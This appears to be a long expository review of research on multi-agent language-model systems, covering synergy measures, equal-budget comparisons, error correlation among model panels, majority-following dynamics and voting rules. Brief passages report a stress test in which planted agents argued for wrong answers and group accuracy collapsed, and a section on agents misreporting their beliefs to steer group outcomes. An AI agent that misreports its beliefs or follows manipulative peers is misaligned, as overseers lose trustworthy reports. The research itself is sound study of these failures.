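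None of this made GPT-4.1 groups significantly more likely to find the number. Redundancy here means that the agents respond to the same goal, and synergy means that their contributions fit together. Neither alone predicted success, but groups with both did better. Agents tend to overshoot together if they only align, and may pull the total in useless directions if they only differ. Failing groups play longer and have more time to develop structure, which could distort the comparison. Riedl therefore measured synergy and redundancy over only the first ten rounds. Evidence that the full prompt improved performance by raising synergy narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance.

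Riedl repeated the game with four other models, using 100 groups for each prompt. The table gives the percentage of groups that succeeded and the percentage with significant differences between agents.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.1 70B | Gemini 2.0 Flash | Qwen3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Success: plain** | 11 | 53 | 60 | 51 |
| **Success: personas** | 14 | 59 | 75 | 71 |
| **Success: personas and thinking about others** | 5.5 | 61 | 71 | 58 |
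| **Differences: plain** | 86 | 68 | 64 | 89 |
| **Differences: personas** | 92 | 77 | 77 | 94 |
| **Differences: personas and thinking about others** | 80 | 86 | 86 | 97 |

The small Llama model mostly failed, although its agents differed from one another in most groups. Its groups kept overshooting in both directions. For Gemini and Qwen3, personas alone produced the highest success rate, even though the full prompt produced more division of labour. Qwen3 reasons at length before it answers. When one of its agents was told that 8 was too low and 9 too high, it would reread its instructions repeatedly, because no whole number lies between them. It often failed to realise that the other agents' guesses had changed, and even when it did, it could not settle on an answer. Riedl reduced the problem by telling agents to repeat their last guess if they caught themselves reconsidering more than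 once.

### What the estimates depend on

The game itself creates some of the synergy. All ten guesses determine whether the total is too high, and every agent then receives the result, so the next guesses depend on the whole group even if no agent considers the others. To account for this, Riedl built a baseline from simple programs that each search for the midpoint independently, and looked for synergy beyond that baseline.

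The findings for the three prompts depend on such corrections. In the main analysis, Riedl sorted the guesses into two categories, high and low. When Riedl used three categories and removed the baseline, only groups with the full prompt showed significant pairwise synergy. When Riedl removed a simple time trend instead, groups with the other two prompts showed it and groups with the full prompt did not. Riedl considers the baseline the stricter test and attributes the other result to sparse data. That may be right, but the evidence for some synergy is much stronger than the evidence for any ranking of the prompts.

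In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) argue that researchers should adopt this approach generally. AI researchers often call a result "emergent" when a system does something that they can't trace to its separate parts. Riedl and Rosas propose a stricter criterion: a system's behaviour is emergent only if it carries synergistic information about outcomes that matter for the task. They apply it to components inside a language model, to groups of agents and to people working with AI. They don't expect everyone to calculate a full decomposition, which becomes intractable with six or more sources, but they think simpler measures are also easier to interpret in these terms.

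The researcher has to choose what counts as a part, which outcome to predict and how far ahead to look, because the theory doesn't specify these. The choice of parts can change the answer completely, as Mediano and colleagues show with XOR. Suppose an observer describes the two agents by A's choice and by whether the choices match. Whether they match then predicts the program's post perfectly by itself, so the bit of information is unique and the synergy is gone, even though the agents haven't changed.

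The measured synergy also depends on the formula for redundancy. Suppose a payment goes through only if two agents both approve it, and each approves half the time at random. Together their decisions carry 0.81 bits of information about the payment, and each alone carries 0.31. The common assumption treats the 0.31 bits as redundant and leaves 0.50 bits of synergy. A stricter measure that Riedl and Rosas describe counts only what an observer could reveal about the payment without revealing anything about either agent's decision. The synergy is 0.31 bits on that measure.

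Small samples also inflate estimates of mutual information, which can make noise look like synergy. Riedl and Rosas recommend correcting for this bias and comparing the result with shuffled data. They warn that synergy in a record of behaviour does not prove what caused it. To make a causal claim, a researcher has to vary something at random, such as the prompt, and see whether the synergy changes.

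Synergy can exist without any interaction between members, even when it is measured perfectly. Suppose three models each vote yes or no at random, without communicating, and the majority wins. One vote gives 0.19 bits of information about the result, two give 0.50 and all three give 1. The result depends on the votes jointly, but only because someone chose a rule that combines them. Synergy is better evidence of integration when it helps predict what the members do next and the task's rules can't explain it.

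### Beating independent agents at equal cost

In this game the groups would do worse than a single agent, though Riedl did not set out to show otherwise. One agent that chose the total by itself could halve the remaining range each round and find any number from 0 to 500 in at most nine rounds. People who pay for multi-agent systems usually care more about performance than about synergy, and a cruder test suits them. It compares a group with independent agents and, like Fan and colleagues' collaboration gain, gives both sides the same budget.

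Many published gains fail this test. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies and found 123 comparisons in which a multi-agent system beat one run of a single model. In 53 of them, the advantage disappeared when the system was compared with several independent runs. In one of these studies, a single run was right 67.0 per cent of the time on average, a debate among five agents was right 71.5 per cent of the time, and a majority vote over the same five agents' answers from *before* the debate was right 74.7 per cent of the time. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents match or beat groups on questions that require several linked steps, when both have the same reasoning budget.

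There is a theoretical reason to expect this when all the members see the same evidence. A message can contain only what its sender worked out from that evidence, so it can't give the reader any information about the answer that the evidence didn't already contain. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves this but notes that it doesn't rule out a benefit from debate. Real models don't extract everything from what they read, and a debate gives them more opportunity to think. Experiments are needed to show whether debate does this better than a vote that uses the same amount of compute.

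He, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Collective Intelligence*, set three levels for a group to reach. They convert the group's tokens into the number n of independent agents that the same tokens would pay for. At level 1, the group beats one agent. At level 2, it beats a majority vote of n agents. Level 3 requires it to beat *pass@n*, the probability that at least one of the n agents is right. If each agent has a 30 per cent chance of being right and n is 5, pass@n is

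1 − 0.7⁵ = 0.83

although a majority of the five would be right only 16 per cent of the time. Even a perfect judge who picked the best of the independent answers could do no better than pass@n. A group that exceeds it must therefore have produced correct answers that its members would not have reached separately.

He and colleagues tested three existing methods (debate, a shared message board and a coordinator that delegates work) on six benchmarks where every agent could see the whole question. None beat the majority vote on any benchmark. The results were different on HiddenBench, where each of four agents holds some facts the others lack, and the facts they all share point to a wrong answer. The table gives results for Qwen3.8-27B agents.

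| | Group accuracy (%) | Pass@n at the same cost (%) | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Message board** | 37 | 70 | 2 |
| **Debate, two rounds** | 69 | 70 | 2 |
| **Debate, three rounds, with a hint that facts are split** | 84 | 73 | 3 |
| **Forwarding facts only** | 96 | 65 | 3 |

Agents that exchanged opinions often adopted conclusions that others had drawn from partial facts. Agents that forwarded the facts did much better, about as well as a single agent with all the facts and an equal budget, which was right 94 per cent of the time. The group's advantage over its members came from pooling facts that the experimenters had divided among them. A high score here therefore measures how well a group pools information, which organisations often need to do because no one in them can read everything.

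The gains from coordination also have to be weighed against the tokens it uses. In another experiment, each agent had the right to read only one message but could transfer that right to another agent. In about a third of the runs, one agent collected enough reading rights to see every fact, and allowing transfers raised accuracy by 18 percentage points. But the groups spent about two thirds of their tokens on waiting and negotiating. They used as many tokens as 21 independent agents and stayed at level 2. Of the six models tested, only Qwen3.8-27B produced groups that regularly organised themselves this way.

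A group can also improve in ways that would not show up in tests of its individual members. For example, He and colleagues repeatedly trained a smaller model on its own groups' discussions. Over five generations, group accuracy on practice tasks like those in HiddenBench rose from 51 to 89 per cent, while an agent working alone with its share of the facts stayed below 18 per cent. The group figures are somewhat optimistic because the researchers also used these tasks to choose which versions to keep.

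### Bug hunters and game builders

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) compares how well coordinated and separate agents find security flaws in 15 open-source programs. Anthropic gave all 45 coordinated agents the same instruction. Each had its own virtual machine, and they shared a forum and reviewed one another's findings. Another agent decided which findings were valid and new. Anthropic assigned the separate agents to particular sections of the code.

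With the model Claude Mythos Preview, the coordinating group found 266 flaws using 27 million tokens, or about 100,000 tokens per flaw. The separate agents found 21 using 6.5 million, or about 310,000 per flaw. But roughly half of the group's findings were outside the core directories where the separate agents had to look. When Anthropic counted only flaws in those directories, the two methods seemed comparable in tokens per flaw.

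The group found only 12 of the 21 flaws that the separate agents found. The agents in the group built tools and specialised in different kinds of flaw, even though Anthropic found in other tests that copies of a model tend to make the same choices. This specialisation suggests some integration. However, the agents in the group could both communicate and choose where to search, while the separate agents could do neither. Separate agents that could choose where to search might have found many of the extra flaws, and Anthropic reports no such comparison.

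Flaws in different files are largely independent, so one agent's mistake doesn't ruin another's work. To study a task where agents depend more on each other, Anthropic asked groups of 10 to 80 agents to spend 12 hours building a text-based fantasy game. It measured what share of proposed code changes ended up in the main version and how much of the code in an agent's files came from other agents.

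Agents running two older models, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, worked on the same files but got in each other's way. With 80 agents, each model proposed around 900 changes and completed few of them. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview completed most of theirs, but they avoided conflict by hardly sharing files. Only Sonnet 5 combined a high completion rate with a lot of shared work. Telling the agents what roles to take, or appointing one of them chief executive, made little difference, and the games were bad in every case.

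Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview would have seemed to cooperate well if we had looked only at completed changes. But a group whose members each look after their own files can run smoothly with very little integration, though some separation is sensible in any software team. Because all the games failed, we also can't tell from the trial whether Sonnet 5's closer collaboration helped.

### Integration without a goal

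Synergy and superior performance can both be evidence that a group's members are integrated, meaning that their actions fit together in a way that matters, but neither establishes that the group has a goal. Rosas and colleagues found a positive Ψ, of 0.58 bits, in the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off according to fixed rules. Patterns known as particles move across the grid, and the types of particle present predict later types better than the separate cells do. Yet nobody would say that a particle has a goal. Rosas and colleagues also found a positive Ψ for the centre of simulated flocks of birds when the birds kept a moderate distance from one another. Riedl likewise warns against inferring sophisticated cognition from synergy.

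A group can also have a goal with hardly any synergy among its members. Suppose the nine runs that repair a website always propose the same command. Their proposals are then redundant, since any one predicts the next step as well as all nine. But the system still seems to meet List and Pettit's conditions. It would do no better than a single run while using nine times the compute, so it would also fail the equal-budget test.

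In Riedl's game, every prompt told the agent to help its group reach the number, so the members' own goals are enough to explain why they tried. Replacing one agent with a program that always guesses 0 would not reveal much more. The others would hear "too low" more often and raise their guesses, but so would agents that merely followed the feedback. Giving news to a single member and seeing whether the whole group changes course would be more informative. The agents in the guessing game have no way to pass news on, but Anthropic's bug hunters do. An experimenter could tell one of the 45 that the owners of a program no longer want reports about it, and see whether the other 44 move on to the remaining programs.

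## How alike the members are, and what that predicts

Riedl's guessing groups did badly when all their agents moved in the same direction. Groups that vote have a related problem, because a majority can outvote a mistake only if most members don't make it. The similarity of the members therefore affects both how much voting improves on their individual answers and how easily an observer can predict the group.

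### Condorcet's jury theorem

In the eighteenth century, Nicolas de Condorcet showed that when a group settles a yes-or-no question by majority vote, the majority's accuracy rises towards certainty as the group grows. This holds if each member is right more than half the time and the members' errors are independent, so that one member's mistake makes another's no more likely. Suppose three members with independent errors are each right 70 per cent of the time. All three are right with probability 0.7³ = 0.343, and exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.7² × 0.3 = 0.441, so the majority is right 78.4 per cent of the time. With five members the figure is 83.7 per cent, and with 101 members it is more than 99.99 per cent. If members are right 40 per cent of the time, a majority of three is right 35 per cent of the time, and larger groups do worse.

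Dietrich and List's Theorem 4 extends this to numerical estimates and to any number of questions. It assumes that the members' errors are independent given the truth, that all members have the same chances of each error, and that they are competent. A competent member has a better than even chance of not guessing too low, and also of not guessing too high. Under these assumptions, the median becomes more accurate as the group grows, and its chance of being exactly right approaches 1.

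Competent members can still be wrong most of the time. Suppose each forecaster of next month's machine breakdowns guesses too low 40 per cent of the time, too high 40 per cent and exactly right 20 per cent. In a large group, the guesses split in about the same proportions, so the middle guess is correct. Dietrich and List give a real example, which Francis Galton reported in 1907. About 800 people in a contest at an English fair guessed the weight of an ox, and their median guess was 1,207 pounds when the true weight was 1,198.

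The theorem would also solve the problem of contradictory majorities. If the group is almost certain to be right about every question, it is almost certain to be consistent, because true answers can't contradict each other.

Dietrich and List, however, consider the assumptions very unrealistic. Differences in ability do little harm, since a large group needs only to be competent on average. But members often rely on the same evidence, and if it is misleading, it misleads them all. Suppose models have an 80 per cent chance of answering an ordinary question correctly, but one question in ten is a trap, perhaps because a popular website gives the wrong answer, and their chance on those questions is only 20 per cent. A single model is then right 74 per cent of the time and a majority of three about 82 per cent. A very large group is right on nearly every ordinary question and wrong on nearly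 every trap, so its accuracy approaches 90 per cent. Dietrich and List's Theorem 5 shows that in such cases larger groups are still more reliable if members are competent more often than they are misled, but that their reliability generally has a limit below 100 per cent.

### What a panel of models is worth

Two models have an *error correlation* of 1 if they are wrong on exactly the same cases, and 0 if one model's errors don't help predict the other's. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) uses a formula from survey statistics to convert this correlation into a number of independent votes.

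The formula concerns how much the share of wrong votes varies from case to case. If one member's errors have variance v, the share among n independent members has variance v/n. Among k members with correlation φ between every pair, the variance is v(1 + (k − 1)φ)/k. The number of independent members that would give the same variance is

n_eff = k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

For a hundred voters with a correlation of 0.2, the formula gives 100/20.8, or about 4.8. Adding voters can never raise the number above 1/φ, which is 5 here. The formula assumes that every pair of voters is about equally correlated. It doesn't determine how often the majority is right, which depends on the members' accuracy and how their errors cluster.

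Kohli tested nine models from seven families on three sets of 1,000 language questions. In MNLI and SNLI, the models decided whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or leaves it open. In AlphaNLI, they chose the better of two explanations. The correct answer was the one that most of 100 human annotators gave. The table compares the panel's accuracy with its best member's accuracy and with the accuracy Kohli's simulation predicted if the models' errors were independent.

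| | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority of nine (%)** | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 |
| **Best single model (%)** | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 |
| **Prediction for independent errors (%)** | 94 | 92 | 96 |
| **Mean error correlation** | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| **Effective votes** | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.5 |

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the MNLI questions. If their errors had been independent, fewer than one such case would be expected. When all nine agreed, they were right 91 per cent of the time, so unanimity was much weaker evidence than it looked. The comparison with the best model is a little unfair to the panel, since a developer doesn't know in advance which model will be best. Some of the shared errors may also be defensible readings of ambiguous sentences that most annotators read differently. But annotator disagreement explained only about 7 per cent of the shortfall on MNLI.

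Larger panels don't seem to help much. In *SynthAVE* (2026), a test of automatic labelling for online shops, 21 judge configurations were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, so a model from a new family added more than another model from a family already on the panel. The panel still outperformed every individual judge.

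Li, Yu and Li (2026), in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, extended a test like Kohli's to 32 models and still found only 2.0 to 2.2 effective votes. They point out that this number ignores which wrong label a model picks. If people split 60, 30 and 10 per cent between three labels, a model that picks the second label and one that picks the third are both counted as wrong, though they err in different directions. When they measured how closely the panel's split of votes matched the split among people, the 32 models were worth between 2.3 and 3.8 randomly chosen people.

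They also found that the most accurate models don't make the best panel, because they duplicate one another. In panels of five or seven, replacing at most two of the top models raised a measure of the panel's diversity by 25 to 56 per cent and its accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The models they removed ranked among the top six individually, while the replacements ranked fifteenth or lower. The gain in accuracy is small, though, and finding the right swap requires knowing the correct answers.

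### Fitting the rule to the errors

Correlation can also change how many votes a group should require. Suppose three models review changes to a program, and each approves 80 per cent of good changes and 20 per cent of bad ones. If their errors are independent, a bad change gets majority approval 10.4 per cent of the time but unanimous approval only 0.8 per cent of the time. Requiring unanimity is then a strong safeguard, although it rejects almost half of the good changes.

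Now suppose all three models miss the same bad changes, while their errors on good changes remain independent. One bad change in five gets unanimous approval and the others get no votes. Requiring unanimity still rejects almost half of the good changes but stops no more bad ones than a majority vote would. A change that passes by two votes to one is now certain to be good, whereas one that passes unanimously may not be.

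Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, studied less extreme cases. They collected 174,384 votes from 28 models that had to approve or reject factual claims, solutions to mathematical problems, programs, and answers to questions that invite common misconceptions. In their model, each vote depends partly on a factor that all members share and partly on one of the member's own. The correlation ρ between members' underlying inclinations measures how much the shared factor matters, and it is larger than φ for the same votes. If each member is right with probability p, above one half, the error rate of an infinitely large majority is

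Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p) / √ρ)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Li and Hai found an average ρ of about 0.6 between openly available models from different families. With p = 0.8, a single model is wrong 20 per cent of the time and an infinite committee of such models would still be wrong about 14 per cent of the time.

For repeated runs of one model, the median ρ was 1.00, and taking the majority of three runs gained almost nothing. This supports treating the nine runs in the arithmetic vote as one agent answering nine times, at least when the task is to approve or reject something. Runs that write out a long solution have more chances to diverge.

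On average, the correlation was about the same for good cases as for bad ones, but it could differ for particular pairs of models. Li and Hai estimated the correlations on half of the cases and used them to choose voting thresholds for the other half. Choosing a threshold according to how serious each kind of mistake was reduced the average loss on their scale from 60.3 under a simple majority to 52.5, even when they assumed that errors were independent. Including the correlations reduced it further, to 50.8. Most of the improvement therefore came from considering the seriousness of mistakes, which can be done without modelling correlation. The correlations mattered more for forecasting committees' losses on new cases. The model accounted for 97 per cent of the variation in those losses when it included correlations, compared with 84 per cent when it assumed independence.

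A group can also give its more accurate members more weight. For a question with two possible answers, the best weight for a member who is right with probability π is log(π/(1 − π)), if members' errors are independent. One member who is right 90 per cent of the time then has a weight of 2.20, which is more than the combined weight of five members who are each right 60 per cent of the time (5 × 0.405 = 2.03).

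Estimating how reliable each model is normally requires a set of questions with known answers, but *A Jury, Not an Electorate* (Rozza, Mambelli and colleagues, 2026) uses only the agreement between models. Its program estimates which answers are probably correct, scores the models against those estimates, uses the scores to improve the estimates, and repeats until the scores settle. Nine small models combined using these scores answered 76.9 per cent of 1,560 questions correctly, 2.0 percentage points more than the best of them did alone. Combining the models with weights fitted to known answers worked about equally well.

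The method assumes that members' errors are independent given the true answer. If several members share a mistake, they agree with one another and so look reliable. The same problem can also affect schemes that reward members for agreeing. Kohli tried a closely related method and also tried weighting members by accuracy. Neither closed more than 11 per cent of the gap between the panel and independent voters, even with access to the correct answers.

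Past performance can also mislead through *contamination*, where a model has already seen the answers in its training data. In *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, Douven (2026) asked 15 models for the probability of events on a prediction market, using 254 yes-or-no questions whose outcomes were already known. Large commercial models appeared to be 35.8 per cent better than small ones that run on a personal computer. The gap was only 8.9 per cent on the 94 questions settled after every model's training ended, so much of the large models' apparent forecasting skill was probably memorisation. Weights that Douven had fitted to older questions still beat simple averages and every individual model on those 94 questions, which is encouraging for weighted panels. But anyone who estimates competence or error correlation from old questions risks measuring memorised answers.

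### A law of conformity

Unlike the voters discussed so far, agents on a message board see one another's votes and may copy them. In *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024) measured how strongly models follow a majority when they have no other reason to prefer either option. *Science Advances* published the final version in 2026 as *AI agents can coordinate via majority-following beyond human scale*.

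Each agent begins with one of two meaningless opinions, such as "k" and "z", and the group starts evenly divided. At every step, a program picks one agent at random, shows it a list of all the others with their opinions, and asks it to choose which opinion to support. Agents have no memory of earlier steps, and nobody asks them to agree. The program also randomly swaps the names of the opinions between steps, so that a model's preference for one letter doesn't decide the result.

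Let m be the first opinion's lead, meaning its supporters minus its opponents, divided by the size of the group. If 30 agents out of 50 support it, m is 0.2. The probability that an agent then chooses the first opinion is approximately

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1]

where tanh is an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. The number β, which De Marzo and colleagues call the *majority force*, measures how strongly an agent follows the others. If β is 0, the agent chooses at random. If β is 3, it joins the 30 with a probability of 77 per cent.

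The critical value of β is 1. At that value, an agent joins a 60 per cent majority with a probability of almost exactly 60 per cent, so the majority tends to stay about the same size. Majorities shrink towards an even split when β is lower, and small majorities grow when it is higher.

Physicists use the same formula for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with the average of all the others. A low β corresponds to a high temperature, at which random motion overwhelms this tendency and the magnetism disappears.

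A growing majority levels off when its lead, m, satisfies m = tanh(βm). With β = 1.5, the lead is about 0.86, which puts 93 per cent of the group on one side. For everyone to agree, the remaining dissenters must happen to switch at about the same time. This happens quickly only if β is above roughly half the natural logarithm of the group's size, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group grows, so beyond a certain size a group is very unlikely to reach consensus in any reasonable time.

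| Model | Approximate largest group that reaches consensus |
|---|---|
| **Llama 3 70B** | 30 |
| **GPT-4o** | 80 |
| **GPT-4 Turbo** | 1,000 |
| **Claude 3.5 Sonnet** | Above 1,000, the largest size tested |

More capable models generally had higher limits. The models tested date from 2023 and 2024, so current models probably have higher limits. De Marzo says in AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* that all the models followed the same law, but the preprint mentions one exception, GPT-3.5 Turbo, which sometimes went against small majorities.

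De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with Dunbar's number, the number of people (roughly 150 to 200) with whom someone can supposedly maintain relationships. ScienceAlert rightly advises caution about the comparison, since people coordinate through relationships and institutions, while these agents only read a list of choices.

The limit may come from how agents read long lists, not from the way opinions spread. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) reports that agents recognise a strong majority in a list of any length, but become worse at recognising a weak one as the list gets longer. De Marzo and colleagues had considered a similar explanation but found no major differences between models, or between list lengths, in simple counting tasks. Researchers could test the explanation by giving agents a tally, such as "260 for k, 240 for z", and seeing whether the limit disappears. If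 it did, developers could raise or lower a group's ability to agree by changing what its members see.

Models also follow majorities on questions that have a right answer. In *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, an agent read the answers and arguments of five others before making the final decision. The researchers had secretly told some or all of them to argue for a wrong answer. Most models coped with one or two such opponents, but their accuracy collapsed with three. With five, Gemma 3 12B's accuracy fell below 10 per cent. *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues, 2026) connects conformity to the spread of misconduct.

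### Alike before they meet

Agents can also make the same choices without copying each other. In an early version of Anthropic's game-building test, 30 agents running on one model started work at the same moment. Eighteen of them created a branch (a separate line of work on the code) with the same name, "mvp-game-loop". When Anthropic asked a swarm to build something impressive, over half of the agents chose either a ray tracer (a program that draws realistic images) or a compiler that can compile itself. These agents could communicate, but those with similar projects still ran into similar failures.

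When agents are this alike, a habit that is harmless in one can cause a breakdown when all of them have it. In another test, agents had to share a computer system with limited capacity, with no other means of coordinating. They set up programs that asked for a turn 30 times a second. In one run the system received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A single agent doing this would probably have caused little trouble, and a developer who tested it alone might not have noticed the habit. Anthropic expects agents in the real world to vary more, since they will have different histories and will not all run on the same model.

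*Language-model groups overstate consensus when replaying human deliberation on a reasoning task* (Shao, 2026) makes it possible to separate likeness from influence. Shao used records of 100 human groups discussing a well-known logic puzzle, in which people choose which of four cards to turn over to test a rule. A group of agents replayed each discussion, with each agent starting from the answer that one of the people had given beforehand. The agents ran on a DeepSeek model, either in its ordinary chat mode or in a mode that reasons at length first.

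About a fifth of the people never posted anything, which may make the human groups look more divided than they were. The fairest comparison uses only the 45 human groups in which everyone posted. Of these, 51 per cent ended in full agreement, compared with 85 per cent of the chat-mode groups and 96 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups.

Shao then hid the agents' messages from one another. In chat mode, agreement fell from 87 to 31 per cent, so most of it came from the agents influencing one another. In reasoning mode, it fell only from 100 to 91 per cent, so nearly all of those agents would have reached the same answer alone, even though they had started from different answers.

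Their agreement also didn't show that they were right. When Shao replaced the letters and numbers on the cards with words such as "maple" and "lantern", 99 per cent of the reasoning-mode groups still agreed, but 74 per cent of all groups agreed on a wrong answer, up from 12 per cent on the original puzzle. The new wording made the rule less natural, so the increase doesn't prove that the model had memorised the original solution. But the high rate of agreement does mean that a researcher who uses groups of models to predict human discussions could seriously overestimate how often people will agree.

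Groups that agree too readily also fail to use what only one member knows. Anthropic had groups of four agents discuss two options, such as two candidates for a job, and then vote. As in HiddenBench, the facts that all four shared pointed to the wrong choice. Groups running on Mythos 5 chose the better option in about 85 per cent of 400 trials, while groups running on the other models did so in 17 to 36 per cent, below the 50 per cent expected by chance. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right, so the problem lay in sharing the facts or in trusting the member who had them.

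### Agreement without a goal

An observer can predict uniform groups more easily, and she doesn't need to treat them as agents to do so. To forecast what most of the 30 agents would call their branch, she could run one agent a few times and take its most frequent choice. For a group that conforms, she needs the group's size and β, and she can estimate β by showing single agents lists of opinions. She can then predict whether the group will agree and roughly how long it will take. She can't predict which opinion will win when the group starts evenly split, because that depends on a few chance choices near the beginning.

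Neither forecast involves a group goal. Jørgensen and colleagues' definition requires a group agent's behaviour to fit the pursuit of a goal when circumstances change, and De Marzo's agents have no goal to pursue. Suppose 1,000 of them have settled on "k" and one switches to "z". With β = 3.75, a value that fits GPT-4 Turbo's results well, that agent has about a 99.9 per cent chance of returning to "k" the next time the program picks it. That probability depends only on what the others chose, so it would be the same if "k" had begun to cause harm that wasn't shown in the list. De Marzo told ScienceAlert that the study had found a basic ingredient of cooperation, but no evidence yet that agents can manage complex joint work.

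Because the experiment gave the agents no goal, it doesn't show what a conforming group with a goal would do. Conformity could help such a group stick to a plan, much as union members go along with decisions they opposed. It could also keep the group from abandoning a failed plan. The nine runs that repair a website may be as uniform as De Marzo's agents, but they change their approach when a repair fails, which makes it plausible to credit that system with a goal.

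Anthropic's groups of four fall somewhere in between. When a Mythos 5 group chose the better candidate, facts that only some members had at first could change how the others voted, so the group's judgment responded to evidence and not just to how many members favored each candidate. But each trial ended with the vote, and the group never had to deal with a candidate who turned out badly.

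## Why members misreport, and rules that reward the truth

Condorcet's theorem and the formulas for weighting accurate members assume that members report what they believe. But a member that cares about the result can sometimes get one it prefers by misreporting its belief. The group may then reach a false judgment even though its members know the truth.

### How a member gains by misreporting

Suppose three agents must decide how many servers a shop needs for a sale. Agent A thinks 10, B thinks 12 and C thinks 20, and each wants the group's figure to be as close as possible to its own. If the group takes the average, honest reports give 14. C can raise this to exactly 20 by reporting 38, but A and B can pull the average down by underreporting. If reports must lie between 0 and 50, the only Nash equilibrium is for A and B to report 0 and C to report 50. The group then orders about 17 servers,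 which none of them thinks is right, and the reports show only that A and B wanted fewer and C wanted more.

The median of the honest reports is 12. C can't raise it by reporting a higher number, and A can't lower it by reporting a lower one, because B stays in the middle either way. Dietrich and List point out that nobody in Galton's contest could have moved the median weight towards their own estimate by submitting a different one. They say a member has an *opportunity to manipulate* a judgment if the group's answer differs from the member's own and the member could move it closer by misreporting. A rule is *non-manipulable* if no member ever has such an opportunity on any question.

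When a group votes on premises, a member can misreport on one question to change the answer to another. *Strategy-proof judgment aggregation* (Dietrich and List, 2007) discusses a university committee that must grant tenure to a candidate if and only if she is good at teaching and good at research. Suppose the committee has three members. Ines thinks the candidate is good at both, Jack thinks she is good only at teaching, and Kim thinks she is good only at research. If they vote honestly on the two premises, each passes by two votes to one and the candidate gets tenure, although Jack and Kim both oppose it. Jack can prevent this by voting that she is a bad teacher, and Kim can prevent it by voting that she is a bad researcher. If both do so, the committee records that she is bad at both, although most of its members think she is good at each.

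The rule alone determines whether members have an opportunity to manipulate, but their incentive to do so also depends on what they care about. Jack and Kim have an incentive to lie if they are *outcome-oriented*, meaning that they care about the decision on tenure. If they are *reason-oriented*, they want the committee to share their views on teaching and research, and voting honestly on those premises is their best choice.

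The committee could also vote directly on tenure. Outcome-oriented members would then have no reason to lie, but the committee would have no official reasons for its decision. Dietrich and List show that, with outcome-oriented members, voting on the premises and voting on the conclusion lead to the same decision in equilibrium. Jack and Kim get the candidate rejected either way. This undermines a main attraction of voting on premises, that the group's decisions are supposed to follow from reasons it has actually accepted.

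### Why voting rules fail on linked questions

Theorem 1 in Dietrich and List's 2026 paper shows that no rule can meet all six of a set of reasonable conditions when questions are linked. Theorem 2 shows that a rule must satisfy two of those conditions, issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity, if it is non-manipulable and accepts any combination of votes from consistent members.

The tenure committee and the average illustrate why. When a rule violates issuewise independence, the group's answer to one question depends on votes about another. In some situation, a member can then change the first answer by lying about the second, as Jack did. Averaging violates reinforcement monotonicity because the average changes when another member adopts it as their own answer. A member can exploit this by exaggerating on the question itself, as C did.

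These two conditions are necessary but not quite sufficient. To protect fully against misreporting, a rule must satisfy issuewise independence and two stricter requirements. First, the group's answer must not change when a member's answer moves closer to it. Second, if a member who agrees with the group changes her answer, the group's answer must not move further in that direction than hers did. The median satisfies all three.

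By Theorem 3, on any non-simple problem, no non-manipulable rule satisfies universality, collective rationality, anonymity and pairwise neutrality. This is because, by Theorem 2, such a rule would also satisfy issuewise independence and reinforcement monotonicity. It would then meet all six conditions, which Theorem 1 rules out.

So a group that faces linked questions has to give something up. The median is safe from manipulation but not always consistent. Voting on premises is consistent, but it protects only the premises from manipulation, not the conclusion. Letting one member decide is consistent and safe, but it ignores everyone else. Theorem 3 resembles the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem about elections. As *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) summarises that theorem, no reasonable voting rule for three or more options is proof against strategic voting in general, unless it is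 a dictatorship.

The theorem doesn't imply that members will lie. They may know too little about the others' votes to see how a lie would help, or they may care about being truthful. But the rule doesn't guarantee either of these, so a designer who relies on one is making an assumption about the members.

### Moen's argument that group agents are redundant

List and Pettit think that a group which repairs contradictions among its members' votes can be an agent in its own right. Moen (2019), in *Redundant Group Agency*, argues that strategic voting undermines this. The argument runs as follows:

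1. A group is an agent only if treating it as one helps to explain and predict its behaviour in a way that studying its members doesn't.
2. When a group judges linked questions, its members often gain by misreporting their beliefs about the questions that matter less to them.
3. The group can then form judgments that don't reflect the evidence it has, including some that every member knows to be false.
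4. An observer who treats the group as an agent expects its beliefs to fit its evidence, so these judgments will surprise her. To make sense of them, she has to study the members' motives.

Moen concludes that the idea of a group agent is redundant, because it works reliably only for groups whose members are unusually honest. Moen accepts that treating a group as an agent sometimes gives correct predictions, but says it is less reliable than treating an individual person as one.

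Moen's main example is a political party with three members, all of whom believe that greenhouse-gas emissions cause global warming. The party votes on premises. Two members think the party shouldn't support cuts in emissions even if emissions cause warming. To make sure the party doesn't support cuts, they vote that emissions don't cause warming, so the party adopts a belief that none of its members holds.

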